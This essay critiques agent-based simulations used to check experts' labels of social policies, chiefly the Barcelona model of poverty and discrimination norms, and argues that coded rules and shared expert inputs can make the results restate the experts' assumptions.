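# When simulations check experts' value judgements about policies: independent evidence or restated assumptions

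## What does it mean to check experts' value labels with a simulation?

Experts who advise on social policy often classify policies by the values at stake in them. A lawyer who works with homeless people may classify a fine for sleeping in the street as discrimination against the poor, and a hydrologist may classify a cap on irrigation as a conservation measure. Such a classification is a value label if the expert makes it before anyone simulates the policy. Some computer scientists check value labels by writing the policies into an artificial society, running it, and seeing whether the policies labelled harmful lead to worse outcomes than the rest. In *Can Poverty Be Reduced by Acting on Discrimination?*, Aguilera, Montes and colleagues (2024) did this for six legal norms in Barcelona. They used labels from NGOs and measured outcomes with an index of inequality.

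When labels and results agree, the agreement looks like a second opinion. Whether it is one depends on what went into the simulation.

### Why not just try the policy?

The obvious way to learn what a social policy does is to give it to some people and not to others. In 2008 the Canadian government put $110 million into a five-year trial of Housing First, which gives homeless people permanent housing straight away, together with support services. The Mental Health Commission of Canada ran the trial with local groups in five cities. According to the Commission's *Main Messages from the Cross-Site At Home/Chez Soi Project*, the researchers followed more than 2,000 participants for two years. People look for a substitute because trials like this are slow and expensive, and this one tested only one policy.

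Besides its cost, random assignment requires a group that goes without help. Also in 2008, New York City engaged outside researchers to evaluate Homebase, a network of neighbourhood centres that help families avoid homelessness. Abt Associates' *Evaluation of the Homebase Community Prevention Program* describes the design as random assignment. The Real Deal's *City denies aid while testing housing program* (2010) reported that the city was refusing help for two years to people who were behind on rent and facing eviction, while researchers tracked whether they became homeless. Some officials and legal aid groups called this unethical and cruel. The city replied that it needed the study to find out whether a $23 million programme worked. The programme did work. Results for America, which catalogues evidence on social programmes, gives the 2013 finding as an average of 22.6 fewer nights in a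 shelter for families in the programme. The critics had a point, since the families without help spent more nights in shelters, but nobody could have given the 22.6 figure before the trial.

Perello-Moragues and Noriega, in *Using Agent-Based Simulation to understand the role of values in policy-making*, note that simulation lets people explore alternative policies without committing resources or disturbing the real social system. Montes, Curto and colleagues (2023), in *An Agent-Based Model for Poverty and Discrimination Policy-Making*, the proposal behind the Barcelona model, likewise hoped to obtain evidence "in a non-invasive way". The idea is much older. During the Great Depression, the economist Jan Tinbergen simulated six policies on a model of the Dutch economy and, based on the results, recommended leaving the gold standard, which the government did. Grüne-Yanoff and Weirich (2010),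 who describe this case in *The Philosophy and Epistemology of Simulation*, are more cautious about later models. They write that most simulations built from individual people cannot make point predictions and instead give the modeller a set of possible scenarios.

### Simulated people

An agent-based model (ABM) is a program in which many simulated individuals follow rules and interact while the modeller observes the collective result. In a traffic model, for example, each simulated driver has a preferred speed and a rule to brake when the gap ahead gets too short. With enough drivers on the road, jams form, even though none of the rules is about jams. *Exploiting Human Resource Requirements to Infer Human Movement Patterns*, a study of disease transmission in Zambia, lists traffic and pedestrian flow among the method's notable successes.

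An ABM differs from a tax calculator because the people in it interact. A finance ministry can estimate the effect of a tax change by computing the new bill for each type of household and adding up the results. Grüne-Yanoff and Weirich class such programs separately from ABMs because no household in them responds to any other. If the people in an ABM barely react to a policy or to one another, the model does roughly what a tax calculator does, but in a more complicated way.

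In an ordinary ABM, the modeller has to anticipate every factor that matters to a decision and write it down as a rule. *LLM Powered Social Digital Twins* (2026) describes this limitation as a knowledge bottleneck. LLM agents get around it by using a large language model to generate each individual's choices from a text prompt. For example, to simulate someone facing a long and confusing application at a public office, the modeller describes the person and the procedure in words, and the language model produces the reaction. *Cross-Cultural Simulation of Citizen Emotional Responses to Bureaucratic Red Tape* (2026) compared emotions generated this way with the results of experiments on human subjects, and concluded that the agents need more sophisticated mechanisms before policymakers can rely on them.

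The use of these simulations is spreading anyway. *Conditional Endorsement* (2026) lists studies of vaccine hesitancy and of a universal basic income in a society of more than 10,000 agents, and notes that even agents built from census data sometimes acted inconsistently with their assigned demographics. *We Need Strong Preconditions For Using Simulations In Policy* (2026) argues that nobody should simulate a population without its participation, which is directly relevant to models of poor people built by researchers who are not poor.

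### From a label to a number

The check has five steps. Household water use makes a convenient illustration, because Noriega and Plaza (2022), in *The Use of Agent-based Simulation of Public Policy Design*, work through how to turn the name of a value into something a program can compute. (In their scheme the people designing the policy choose the values. Comparing the result with an outside expert's label is a further use of the same machinery.)

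1. Experts label the policies. They might classify a subsidy for water-saving devices as serving sustainability.
2. A modeller turns each policy into rules, typically a condition and an effect: if a household buys an approved device, the city refunds part of the price. Whatever the rule leaves out, such as the tedious claim form, does not exist in the simulation.
3. Simulated people live under the rules. Noriega and Plaza's households take an action only when opportunity, capability and motivation coincide, and motivation depends partly on a profile of the household's values.
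4. The program computes an outcome measure, the number that stands for the value at issue. For sustainability it could be water use per head, with a target such as a 15% cut over five years. For equality it is often the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone holds the same amount and close to 1 when one person holds everything.
5. The modeller compares the outcomes with the labels, usually taking a run without the policies as the baseline.

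Only the third step is simulation in the strict sense. The others consist of human judgement and arithmetic, and the choices made in them can change how the policies rank. For example, water use per head is one possible proxy for sustainability, but a river ecologist might have picked the summer water level, which could produce a different ranking.

Perello-Moragues and Noriega's irrigation example, which they call a toy model, shows such a check on a small scale. For thirty simulated years, farmers along a watercourse draw water, grow a crop and sell it. Each farmer is either a "productivist", who cares about money and about getting enough water, or an "environmentalist", who cares somewhat about money and more about the volume of water in the river. Two political factions each propose a policy. The productivity policy allows 10,000 cubic metres of water per hectare a year, lets farms expand,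 and has average money per farmer as its main measure of success. The conservation policy allows 1,000 cubic metres, forbids expansion, and has the river's monthly flow as its measure.

With half the farmers of each type, average money rises faster under the productivity policy, and the river repeatedly drops below the recommended environmental level. These results are unsurprising, since a limit ten times as strict leaves more water in the river almost regardless of what the farmers are like.

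Their second experiment is more interesting. They kept the productivity policy, varied the mix of farmers, and counted how many were "happy", a yes-or-no variable computed from each farmer's own concerns. They found more happy farmers when there were more productivists, "as expected", since the policy and these farmers share the same values by definition. But with no productivists at all, nearly half the farmers were still happy under a policy designed against their values. This is because environmentalists with enough money take only half the water they need, so the river stays healthy even though the law would let them drain it. When some productivists are added, the environmentalists become unhappy. This result wasn't written into any one rule but came from several rules acting together. ABMs are good at producing such results, though this one is still only about simulated farmers.

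### Checking the model

Modellers have a vocabulary for how much they have checked, and people outside the field tend to hear all of it as "tested".

Verification means checking that the program does what its programmers meant it to do. If the law sets a fine of 100 euros, the program should take 100 euros, once, from the right person. Validation means checking that the model represents its real target well enough for a stated purpose. A fully verified program can still represent a city very badly. Sargent (2013) emphasises the purpose in *Verification and validation of simulation models*, arguing that a model can be valid for one set of conditions and invalid for another, and that the modeller should specify the required accuracy before building the model or very early on.

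Calibration means setting a model's free parameters so that its output fits chosen data or expectations. In an epidemic model, the modeller might adjust the chance of infection until each simulated case infects as many others as real cases do. *Agent-Based Modelling* (2020), an overview of the method, gives this as an example of validation, and *Adaptive Agents and Data Quality in Agent-Based Financial Markets* (2023) also describes validation as working through calibration. This common usage blurs the difference between fitting a model and testing it, because matching a number the model was tuned to match does not test the model.

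Face validity is the judgement, usually by experts, that a model's behaviour looks plausible. Checking it takes little effort and catches obvious mistakes. Many studies with LLM agents go no further, according to *Validation is the central challenge for generative social simulation*. When a simulation is used to check value labels, the experts who find its behaviour plausible may be the ones who supplied the labels, in which case their approval adds very little evidence that the labels are right.

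A held-out test compares the model with data or cases not used to build or calibrate it. According to Sargent, the modeller can either build the model on part of the historical data and test it on the rest, or make a forecast and compare it with what later happens.

Comparing a simulation with a real record can reveal that the model leaves something out. Grüne-Yanoff and Weirich describe a simulation of the Anasazi, who farmed a valley in Arizona until about 1300. Simulated households moved according to how much maize the land could yield. The model reproduced the pattern of growth and decline, but it left a small population in the valley after 1300, when the real one had gone, even when the researchers varied the parameters. The researchers concluded that something outside the model had played a part, perhaps social ties to households that were already leaving. No such record exists for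 a policy that no government has enacted, and Sargent thinks very high confidence in a model is usually unattainable when nobody can observe the system it represents.

### Three claims in one result

Suppose experts have labelled a policy as harmful to the poor, and the inequality index rises when the modeller switches the policy on. It is tempting to report this as a single finding. There are three separate claims in it:

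- the policy raises inequality in the model;
- the policy raises inequality in the world;
- the experts' label is correct.

Running the simulation enough times to rule out chance establishes the claim about the model. Applying that claim to the real world requires validation. *[In]Credible Models* (2024), a paper on when governments should trust ABMs, says that a simulation can rank policies from most to least effective under its own assumptions, and that modellers have a duty to explain why this "simulated policy ranking" may not hold for the real system. As an example of what can happen otherwise, the paper describes how fisheries managers relied on a model that overstated how fast North Atlantic cod reproduce, and overfishing brought the stock close to collapse.

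Even if the effect in the world is real, it supports the experts' label only if it is the kind of effect they had in mind. Experts who call an eviction rule harmful may be thinking of people who lose their homes, and a rule could double homelessness while hardly changing an index of wealth inequality. Conversely, a scholarship that lifts a few children out of a poor district may widen inequality within it, but no expert would call the scholarship hostile to the poor.

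### Effects and meanings

Data can show that a label about a policy's effects, such as "raises inequality", is wrong. But some labels, such as "expresses contempt for the poor", are about what a policy means or what its makers intended, and no outcome could settle those, however good the model.

Suppose two welfare offices pay the same sum to the same people on the same day. One sends a bank transfer, while the other makes recipients queue in the street and sign a statement that they have failed to support themselves. Any measure computed from wealth will be identical for both, so it cannot show whether an expert is right to call the second office's procedure contemptuous. The evidence for or against that label is in the wording of the rule, the debates that led to it, and what recipients understand by it.

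Distress is another effect of a policy, so simulating the humiliation too, which LLM agents make easy to attempt, would not show whether the policy expresses contempt. People can shrug off real contempt, and they can feel hurt by a clumsy form that nobody meant badly. Outcomes can be some evidence of intent, for instance if legislators knew that a rule would fall almost entirely on homeless people and passed it when a harmless alternative was available. Even then, the argument depends on what the legislators knew, which a simulated wealth distribution doesn't show.

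Perello-Moragues and Noriega deal with the problem by stipulating a consequentialist view in which values are "meant as their effects", so every label becomes a label about effects before it enters the model. This seems sensible for factions negotiating a water limit, because each side must name what it would count as success. But it does not capture everything that people mean by a value. Melnyk, Edmonds and colleagues (2024), in *Modelling Values in Social, Technical, and Ecological Systems*, point out that the social sciences mostly describe the values people hold, while philosophers also treat values as standards for judging choices. The Barcelona labels do not fit neatly into either category. They concern aporophobia, which the philosopher Adela Cortina defined as "rejection, aversion and fear directed toward the poor", but the model measures outcomes with a Gini coefficient.

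### The worry about circularity

Whoever writes the rules has to know what a policy does to people, and will often ask the experts or already share their view. The experts believe that fines make poor people poorer, and the modeller writes a rule that takes money from poor people. The simulated poor end up poorer, the inequality index rises, and the experts appear to have been right. Even with an honest modeller and an error-free program, the same result would have appeared if the experts had been wrong about real cities, for example because the police never collect the fines. Grüne-Yanoff and Weirich report an argument by the philosopher Eric Winsberg that the justification for letting a simulation stand in for its target depends on trust in the background knowledge used to build it. If that knowledge came from the experts, the simulation can still reveal consequences they had overlooked,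 as it did with the contented environmentalist farmers, but it gives no independent reason to believe what they said about fines.

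## What did the Barcelona poverty model show about policies that experts had already labelled?

The Barcelona model is a good one to check for this circularity because its builders published its rules in a short table that anyone can compare with the results. Aguilera and colleagues found that switching on three norms labelled "non-discriminatory" together lowered the Gini coefficient by 18.8%, while switching on three labelled "discriminatory" together raised it by 20.8%. When the same six norms were switched on one at a time, their effects matched the labels much less closely.

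### A hundred agents, four districts

One hundred agents live on a ten-by-ten grid, with workplaces, schools, hospitals and leisure spots placed at random. A run simulates four months in 2,880 steps of about an hour each. The program draws each agent's age, gender, income, rent and other attributes from statistics for four districts: Eixample, Gràcia, Les Corts and Sarrià-Sant Gervasi. Most of the figures come from the city council. NGOs added data on people missing from the council's databases, such as homeless people and immigrants without an address.

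The four districts are a strange set for a study of poverty because they exclude the Raval neighbourhood. *Agent-based Modeling meets the Capability Approach for Human Development* (Aguilera, Osman and Curto, 2025), a follow-up by three of the model's five authors, reports that most of Barcelona's homeless people are in the Raval.

The model also has a much higher share of homeless people than Barcelona. In runs without any norms, 23.84% of agents end up bankrupt and 28.3% of those are homeless, or nearly 7 in every 100 agents. The follow-up reports 1,063 people sleeping rough in Barcelona in 2022, out of a population of about 1.6 million. Some exaggeration is unavoidable with 100 agents, since a realistic share would round to zero, but it means the size of an effect in the model doesn't indicate its size in Barcelona.

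### How an agent spends its evening

Every agent has a status (employed, unemployed, retired or homeless) and a list of needs. The needs come from the psychologist Abraham Maslow's hierarchy, which runs from food and shelter through safety and belonging to esteem. The modellers left out the top level, self-actualisation. Each need has a satisfaction level between 0 and 1 that decays over time, at a rate that depends on the need and on the agent's status. At step $t$ the agent picks the action with the highest score:

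$$a_t = \underset{a \in \mathcal{A}}{\arg\max} \left[ \sum_{c \in C} \left( \sum_{n \in \mathcal{N}_c} \mathrm{Sat}_s(n,a) \cdot \mathrm{Urg}_t(n) \right) \cdot \mathrm{Imp}(c) \right]$$

- $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of actions open to the agent. Only an employed agent can go to work, for example, and only a homeless one can go to a reception centre.
- $C$ is the set of need categories, and $\mathcal{N}_c$ is the set of needs in category $c$.
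- $\mathrm{Sat}_s(n,a)$ is how far an agent of status $s$ expects action $a$ to satisfy need $n$, from 0 to 1. The modellers filled in a table of these values for each status.
- $\mathrm{Urg}_t(n)$ is the urgency of the need, which is 1 minus its current satisfaction.
- $\mathrm{Imp}(c)$ is the weight of the category, also from 0 to 1.

In an example with invented numbers, an agent's satisfaction is 0.2 for food and 0.5 for friendship, so the urgencies are 0.8 and 0.5. Physiological needs have weight 1 and belonging has weight 0.6. Shopping satisfies food fully and friendship not at all, so it scores 0.8. Going out satisfies friendship fully and food a little (0.3), so it scores 0.24 + 0.30 = 0.54, and the agent goes shopping. The program then raises food satisfaction by 0.5, half the table value, to 0.7. At the next step shopping scores only 0.3 and going out scores 0.39, so the agent goes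 out.

Agents have less freedom than the formula suggests. They choose their own activities only from 5 pm. Employed agents must work a set number of hours, and everyone must sleep at night. An agent who cannot afford food cannot shop for it, regardless of the scores.

The formula also contains nothing that represents the law. An agent who has been fined for stealing food gives theft the same score as before, unless the fine has changed its needs, its status or what it can afford. People who defend such fines usually claim that they deter theft, but the prospect of a fine cannot deter agents in this model. Aguilera and colleagues also assume that all agents know the rules and follow them perfectly, which, taken literally, would mean that no agent is ever fined.

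The modellers set the weights, decay rates and satisfaction tables through trial runs. They watched how wealth, actions and needs developed for each status and adjusted the numbers until the behaviour looked typical. They therefore calibrated the model against expectations, and they report no comparison with records of how people in Barcelona spend their time or money.

### Six norms in code

The NGOs that supplied the labels specialise in the law on poverty and homelessness. The head of the legal team at Arrels Fundació, a Barcelona charity for homeless people, also helped the researchers select and understand the policies. So the labels, the choice of policies and the account of what each policy does depend partly on the same source.

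The program contains the six norms in this form:

| Norm | Label | Condition | Coded effect | Gini when applied alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Unemployment benefit | Non-discriminatory | Unemployed, when a month has passed | Wealth +700 | Falls |
| 2. Minimum income | Non-discriminatory | Wealth of zero or less, when a month has passed | Wealth +735 | About +3.5% |
| 3. Housing | Non-discriminatory | Homeless, when a month has passed | A home; status becomes "unemployed" | About +3.5% |
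| 4. Fine | Discriminatory | Sleeps on the street or steals food; wealth of zero or more | Wealth −500 | About +3.5% |
| 5. Prison for unpaid fines | Discriminatory | Sleeps on the street or steals food; wealth of zero or less | Prison and a debt of 500 | +18.3% |
| 6. Eviction | Discriminatory | Wealth of zero or less, when a month has passed | Loses home | +4.7% |

The experts' label for a norm is recorded beside the norm's number, but the simulated agents don't use it, so swapping all six labels would not change any outcome. The experts could still influence the results through what they told the modellers about the norms.

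The printed code, a simplified version, also omits details that matter to the labels. Unemployment benefit in Spain requires past contributions, but the coded rule pays every unemployed agent. In the 2023 proposal, Montes and colleagues had described the minimum income as open to people with a home address, residency and a bank account. A homeless person might reasonably call the address requirement discriminatory. The 2024 rule omits this requirement, and anyone with nothing qualifies.

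Norm 5 has a different problem. It presupposes norm 4, because in law prison replaces a fine that someone cannot pay. The researchers also ran norm 5 without norm 4, and the 18.3% figure comes from that run. In it, the simulated city jails people for failing to pay a fine that doesn't exist, while people with money sleep on the street or steal without being fined.

### What happened to the Gini

Each of the six norms can be on or off, which gives 64 combinations, and the researchers ran each combination ten times. For each combination, they pooled the final wealth (income minus spending) of all 1,000 agents and compared its Gini coefficient with that of the runs without norms. They also counted the agents who finished bankrupt.

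Only norm 1 lowered the Gini coefficient when applied alone. The minimum income and housing norms raised it slightly, although their labels suggested they would lower it. The other four of the six norms moved it in the direction their labels suggested.

Some of these effects are small enough to be due to chance. The lowest Gini was 0.405 ± 0.018, from the three non-discriminatory norms together, and the highest was 0.600 ± 0.020. If 0.405 is 18.8% below the baseline, the baseline is about 0.50, and a 3.5% rise is less than 0.02. If the ± figures are the spread between runs, as they seem to be, and the baseline runs vary about as much, a gap of that size between two sets of ten runs would occur by chance about one time in twenty. Every norm is also compared with the same ten baseline runs, so if those happened to come out low, norms 2, 3, 4 and 6 would all look harmful. The evidence that the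 minimum income, housing or the fine raises inequality is therefore weak.

Adding a minimum income and housing to the three discriminatory norms seems to have made no measurable difference. The five norms together (norms 2 to 6) produced the highest value, and so apparently the worst society in the experiment, which looks like a larger departure from the labels. But the three discriminatory norms alone already come to about 0.60, if they raise a baseline of 0.50 by 20.8%. The coded amounts may partly explain why the two extra norms made no measurable difference. One fine takes two-thirds of a month's minimum income, and the printed rule doesn't stop the program from imposing another the next night.

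Norms 1 and 5 produce most of the joint effects. Norm 5 alone accounts for 18.3 of the 20.8 points by which the discriminatory set raises the Gini. In the other set, unemployment benefit alone cuts bankruptcy from 23.84% of agents to 7.9%, and adding the minimum income and housing lowers it only slightly further, to 6.96%.

Aguilera and colleagues also plot all 64 combinations and observe that the Gini generally rises with the proportion of discriminatory norms. Because all 64 points come from the same six norms, they give less evidence than 64 independent results would. The plot would slope upwards even if only norms 1 and 5 had any effect. Combinations with norm 5 but not norm 1 sit towards the right of the plot, because on average 69% of their norms are discriminatory, compared with 31% for combinations with norm 1 but not norm 5.

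The researchers had earlier proposed an analysis that would have shown this. In *A Norm Optimisation Approach to SDGs* (2022), Curto, Montes and colleagues proposed computing a Shapley value for each norm, a measure from game theory that gives the average change in the outcome from adding that norm, taken over every order in which the norms could be added. The calculation needs a result for every subset of norms, which the 64 combinations supply. The 2024 paper does not report these values.

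### Which results needed a simulation?

One way to separate the simulation's contribution from the modellers' is to compute a fixed-behaviour baseline, which applies each norm's direct effect while nobody changes behaviour. Without norms, about 17% of agents finish bankrupt and unemployed, and about 7% finish bankrupt and homeless. Norm 1 pays the unemployed but not the homeless. With norm 1 on, 7.9% of agents finish bankrupt, all of them homeless. This is close to the baseline result, which comes from removing everyone eligible for the payment from the bankrupt group.

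The direction of the effects of norms 4 and 5 is just as predictable. A fine for sleeping on the street takes money mainly from people with very little, and putting people who have nothing into debt can only leave them worse off. Because every agent must sleep, a homeless agent has little chance of avoiding the offence unless a reception centre takes it in.

The size of norm 5's effect is harder to explain. With that norm alone, 37% of agents finish bankrupt, and all of them have homeless status. But norm 5 as printed does not take away anyone's home. Presumably another part of the program changes the status of agents who go to prison, or they lose their homes in some other way. Either could be a sensible assumption about prison, but the largest effect in the study seems to depend on that assumption.

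The simulation had the most to add on eviction. Norm 6 moves no money, so a fixed-behaviour calculation would put its effect on wealth at zero. The 4.7% rise must therefore come from what happens to agents after they lose their homes. It agrees with the experts' label, but it is small, and the researchers do not trace how it happens.

The three discriminatory norms have a joint effect on inequality of 20.8%, less than the 26.5% sum of their separate effects. One would hope to see the norms compound, because poverty traps are a good reason to build an agent-based model. In this kind of trap, an agent falls behind and loses its home, sleeps on the street, gets a fine, cannot pay, and goes to prison. Any such trap in the model does not show up as extra inequality.

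The non-discriminatory norms do interact, but the interaction comes more from how the model is coded than from conditions in Barcelona. An agent who receives a home is reclassified as "unemployed" and, if norm 1 is also active, collects 700 in unemployment benefit. Aguilera and colleagues count this among the advantages of combining the norms. In reality, many people who have slept rough for years would not have paid enough contributions to qualify for that benefit.

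### Where labels and results come apart

The most puzzling result in the paper is that 26.6% of agents finished bankrupt with the minimum income, slightly more than without any norms. The minimum income goes only to agents with nothing, and at 735 it pays more than the unemployment benefit that worked so well. In a calculation that held agents' behaviour fixed, it would narrow the gap.

Aguilera and colleagues explain the weak effects of norms 2 and 3 by how many agents they reach. They say the minimum income affects everyone equally and so barely changes the distribution, while housing affects too few people to matter. That passage swaps the two numbers, calling housing norm 2 and the minimum income norm 3, but the next paragraph matches the table again. They also list norm 5 once among the non-discriminatory norms. Even with the numbers corrected, the explanation doesn't fit the printed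 rule, which pays the minimum income only to agents at zero or below. Perhaps the payment comes too rarely, or rent uses it up before the run ends, or the program has a mistake in it. Someone could check these possibilities in the code, which is public.

Without norms, more than a quarter of the bankrupt agents were homeless. With norm 3 none were, although about as many agents were bankrupt as before. A homelessness charity would call that a great success, but the Gini index rose by about 3.5%, as it did under the fine for sleeping on the street. The index measures inequality of wealth and doesn't include housing, so the rise shows that it was the wrong measure for norm 3 and doesn't count against the experts' label.

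These mismatches count somewhat in the model's favour. If the researchers had adjusted the program until its results matched every label, norms 2 and 3 would presumably have lowered the Gini. The model could produce results that conflicted with the experts' labels, at least for norms whose effect on wealth was not obvious from the code.

### "Fit our expectations"

In their introduction, Aguilera and colleagues write that no empirical evidence yet shows that aporophobia hinders poverty reduction, and that they aim to fill this gap. They conclude that they have provided evidence of a correlation between discriminatory norms and wealth inequality, and add that the results "fit our expectations".

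In the 2022 project plan, Curto and colleagues already expected "to provide evidence that aporophobia is a brake" on poverty reduction. On the project's website at the Artificial Intelligence Research Institute in Barcelona (IIIA-CSIC), the *Strategy* page lists an aim to "evidence impact that aporophobia has on poverty levels", and the *Methodology* page describes norms that act as "enhancers or mitigators" of aporophobia. Announcing a hypothesis in advance is good practice, but the coded effects of the two norms that drive the joint results could hardly have contradicted this one.

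The same plan listed an "ungrounded social model" among the project's risks. To address this, the researchers planned to survey people's attitudes to the poor and use the results to build agents with aporophobic attitudes. Montes and colleagues later dropped those agents because there was too little psychological research on bias against the poor to support them, and used the laws as proxies instead. This was reasonable, but it changed what the model could test. The introduction to the 2024 paper gives the usual argument for why aporophobia matters, which is that politicians find it harder to pass laws that help the poor when people blame the poor for their poverty. The model doesn't include voters, politicians or blame, and the researchers explicitly assume that agents cannot influence which norms apply. It can show that certain rules make the simulated poor poorer, but it can't test the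 claim that needed evidence, that contempt for the poor keeps good laws from passing.

Aguilera and colleagues acknowledge much of this. They call the model a proof of concept and say that poverty is about more than wealth. They also say that the population should represent the city fully, the model should cover more policies, such as education, and the outcomes should include homelessness and evictions. Adding those outcomes would deal with the odd result on housing, but none of the three changes would address how far the effects coded into the model determine its results.

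Later work did not always repeat the finding's caveats. *Tackling Social Bias against the Poor* (Curto, Kiritchenko and colleagues, 2025) cites the 2024 paper in a list of related work as research on "the correlation between aporophobia and increased wealth inequality", without mentioning that the correlation is between labels and simulated outcomes. Curto is an author of both papers. Aguilera, the first author of the 2024 paper, is more cautious in *Agent-based Modeling for Policy-Making in Inequity Contexts*, a short account of doctoral research from 2025, writing that "technical and conceptual refinements are needed" before the model can be informative about the real world.

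### From wealth to health

In its 2025 follow-up, the group moved from the Gini to the capability approach, a framework from the economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum for judging a society by what people are able to do and be. A person who gains a home would count as better off under this approach even with no money in the bank. The researchers also planned to show the model's workings and results to non-profits in focus groups.

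*Agents Trusting Agents?* (Aguilera, Curto and colleagues, 2025) reported the first results, from a model of healthcare for homeless people in Barcelona. In the model's version of the current rules, homeless people who are not registered residents must deal with a social worker and register before they can see a primary care doctor. The proposed policy removes that requirement. The researchers put 8 or 16 homeless agents and 15 social workers on a seven-by-seven grid and ran the model with and without the policy. With the policy, capabilities and health were better and public spending was lower.

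Health and hospital admissions are much closer to what a homelessness charity cares about than a wealth index is. But the direction of the result is again easy to predict from the set-up. All the agents start ill, their health declines at every time step without care, and the current rules make unregistered agents do something extra before they can see a doctor. A hospital admission costs 1,000 euros and a primary care visit 30, so early treatment saves money almost automatically. Domain experts set the weights in the capability score, and the researchers thank a contact at Arrels for sharing her law proposal.

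The modellers also calibrated how willing agents are to engage with social workers. They lacked data on individuals, so they generated artificial decisions from a formula, using profiles that matched published statistics on homelessness, and then estimated the formula's coefficients from those decisions. This checks that the estimation method works, but it provides no evidence of how much homeless people in Barcelona trust social workers, because no homeless person made any of the decisions.

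## How can the conclusion get into the model before it is run?

The researchers who built the healthcare model disclosed that they had generated the decisions they used for calibration, so readers can allow for it. More often, the conclusion gets into a simulation without even the modellers noticing. When modellers use a simulation to check value labels, this can happen in at least six ways, and one study can combine several.

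### The label already means the outcome

Suppose an expert calls a tax regressive, meaning that it takes a larger share of income from the poor than from the rich, and a simulation then shows the same thing. The expert had to work out who pays what before applying the label, so the agreement shows only that the expert and the program made the same calculation.

"Discriminates against the poor" is more ambiguous. If it means hostility, as in Cortina's definition of aporophobia, a policy with that label may or may not make poor people poorer. If it means that a policy leaves them further behind everyone else, rising inequality is part of what the label means. Aguilera and colleagues do not report which meaning the NGOs had in mind when they labelled the six norms.

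A value's meaning can also change when modellers define it for a simulation. In *On three ethical aspects involved in using agent-based social simulation for policy-making*, Perello-Moragues, Noriega and colleagues start from a published definition of social justice as the "preservation and protection of those who are at disadvantage in society". For water policy, they interpret this as redistribution of wealth and equal opportunities, then choose indicators such as the percentage of household income spent on utilities. Once social justice is defined as redistributing wealth, a falling inequality index is no longer separate evidence that a policy serves it.

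Partial overlap between measures also causes problems. *The regression trap*, a paper on how psychologists choose what to target when they try to change behaviour, discusses questionnaires that measure people's attitudes and the social norms they perceive. Each measure picks up some of both, which can distort how important either one looks. Similarly, a label that is half about money will tend to correlate with a wealth index before any simulation is run.

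A quick check is to ask the experts to name a policy that would deserve the label without having the outcome. If they can't think of one, they are probably using the outcome to define the label. Experts who use the label to mean hostility will easily think of an example, such as a separate back entrance for benefit claimants.

### The same experts at every stage

Experts can label the policies, explain to the modellers what the policies do, and then judge whether the results look plausible. In their 2025 framework, Aguilera and colleagues planned their healthcare simulation in enough detail to show who was to supply what.

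The framework translates the capability approach into a Markov decision process. This is a standard way of describing choices that someone makes step by step, and it has four parts:

- The state is everything about the current situation that matters for what happens next. Here it includes a person's resources, characteristics, needs and values.
- The actions are what the person might do. An action that is possible represents a capability, and an impossible one represents a capability the person has been deprived of.
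- The transition probabilities give the chance that an action leads to each new state. They represent "conversion factors", which determine whether someone can make use of a resource. If the resource is a bicycle, the conversion factors include whether the person can ride, whether the law allows it, and whether there is snow on the road.
- The rewards are numbers for how well the result satisfies the person. Short-term rewards represent urgent needs, and long-term rewards represent values.

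In state $s$, the agent takes the action with the highest combined reward:

$$a = \underset{a'}{\arg\max}\; \left[\, Q_s(s,a') \oplus Q_l(s,a') \,\right]$$

$Q_s$ and $Q_l$ are the short-term and long-term rewards the agent can expect from action $a'$, and $\oplus$ combines them. Aguilera and colleagues left the method of combining them for later work, though they leaned towards letting values override needs. For example, someone who urgently needs a bed may still avoid social services because they value security.

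Their worked example has two sick people, only one of whom is registered as a resident. The registered person can get medical attention, which improves their health with probability 1 and earns a reward of +10, or go without, which worsens it with probability 1 and earns −10. The law makes medical attention impossible for the unregistered person. So the registered person recovers and the other gets sicker. The researchers present this as an illustration and list its assumptions, which already contain the whole result.

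For the full model, they planned to draw on these sources:

| Part of the model | Source | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Policies to test | Proposals from Salut Sense Llar, an organisation of doctors who treat homeless people, and from Arrels | Experts |
| Barriers to care | Salut Sense Llar's account, reduced in the example to all or nothing | Experts, simplified by modellers |
| Effect of care on health | Always positive in the example; published studies motivate the assumption | Modellers |
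| Size of the rewards | +10 and −10 in the example | Modellers |
| Profiles of homeless agents | Anonymised surveys that non-profits collect every year | Data |
| Priorities among capabilities | Needs that poor people expressed in World Bank research, and interviews by the charity Cáritas | Data |
| Registration categories | Descriptions by social services workers | Experts |
| Feedback on the mechanism and results | Focus groups with non-profits and other specialists | Experts |

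Some of the data could surprise the experts. According to Aguilera and colleagues, affiliation, meaning contact with others and taking part in society without discrimination, has the same priority as bodily health in the World Bank and Cáritas material, while "life", meaning not dying prematurely, is on a lower level together with play. A modeller who had asked only doctors might well have got a different order. These data affect the agents' priorities, but whether the law keeps people from a doctor, and whether the doctor helps, depends on what the experts and modellers put in.

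Experts know far better than a computer scientist what happens at the front desk of a Barcelona clinic, so it is reasonable to consult them. But if they also judge the model's results, they accept the ones they expected and question the surprising ones, which often leads to changes in the program. After a few rounds, the model agrees with the experts partly because earlier disagreements led to revisions.

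One can detect the problem by writing a name next to every input and judgement, as in the table, and then looking for someone who could have rejected the results and had no part in the labels.

### The rule changes the measure directly

Take five people with wealth of 0, 500, 1,000, 2,000 and 4,000. With wealth $x_i$ sorted from poorest to richest, the Gini coefficient of $n$ people is:

$$G = \frac{2\sum_{i=1}^{n} i\,x_i}{n\sum_{i=1}^{n} x_i} - \frac{n+1}{n}$$

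For these five it is 2 × 32,000 / (5 × 7,500) − 1.2 = 0.507. Now change one person's wealth at a time:

| Change | Wealth afterwards | Gini |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0; 500; 1,000; 2,000; 4,000 | 0.507 |
| The poorest receives 700 | 500; 700; 1,000; 2,000; 4,000 | 0.405 |
| The second poorest pays 500 | 0; 0; 1,000; 2,000; 4,000 | 0.571 |
| The richest pays 500 | 0; 500; 1,000; 2,000; 3,500 | 0.486 |

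The payment lowers inequality by 20% and the fine on the second poorest raises it by 13%. An expert who had labelled the payment as good for the poor and the fine as bad for them would appear to be right on both counts, although nobody in the example made a decision or met anyone else. The 700 and 500 match the unemployment benefit and the fine in the Barcelona model, but the five people are invented, and any closeness between these Gini values and the published ones is a coincidence. (The lowest Gini in Barcelona was also 0.405.)

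The last row shows that a fine can also reduce inequality if a rich person pays it. In general, a payment too small to change anyone's place in the order lowers the Gini coefficient if the recipient's rank, counting from the poorest, is below

$$\frac{n + 1 + nG}{2}$$

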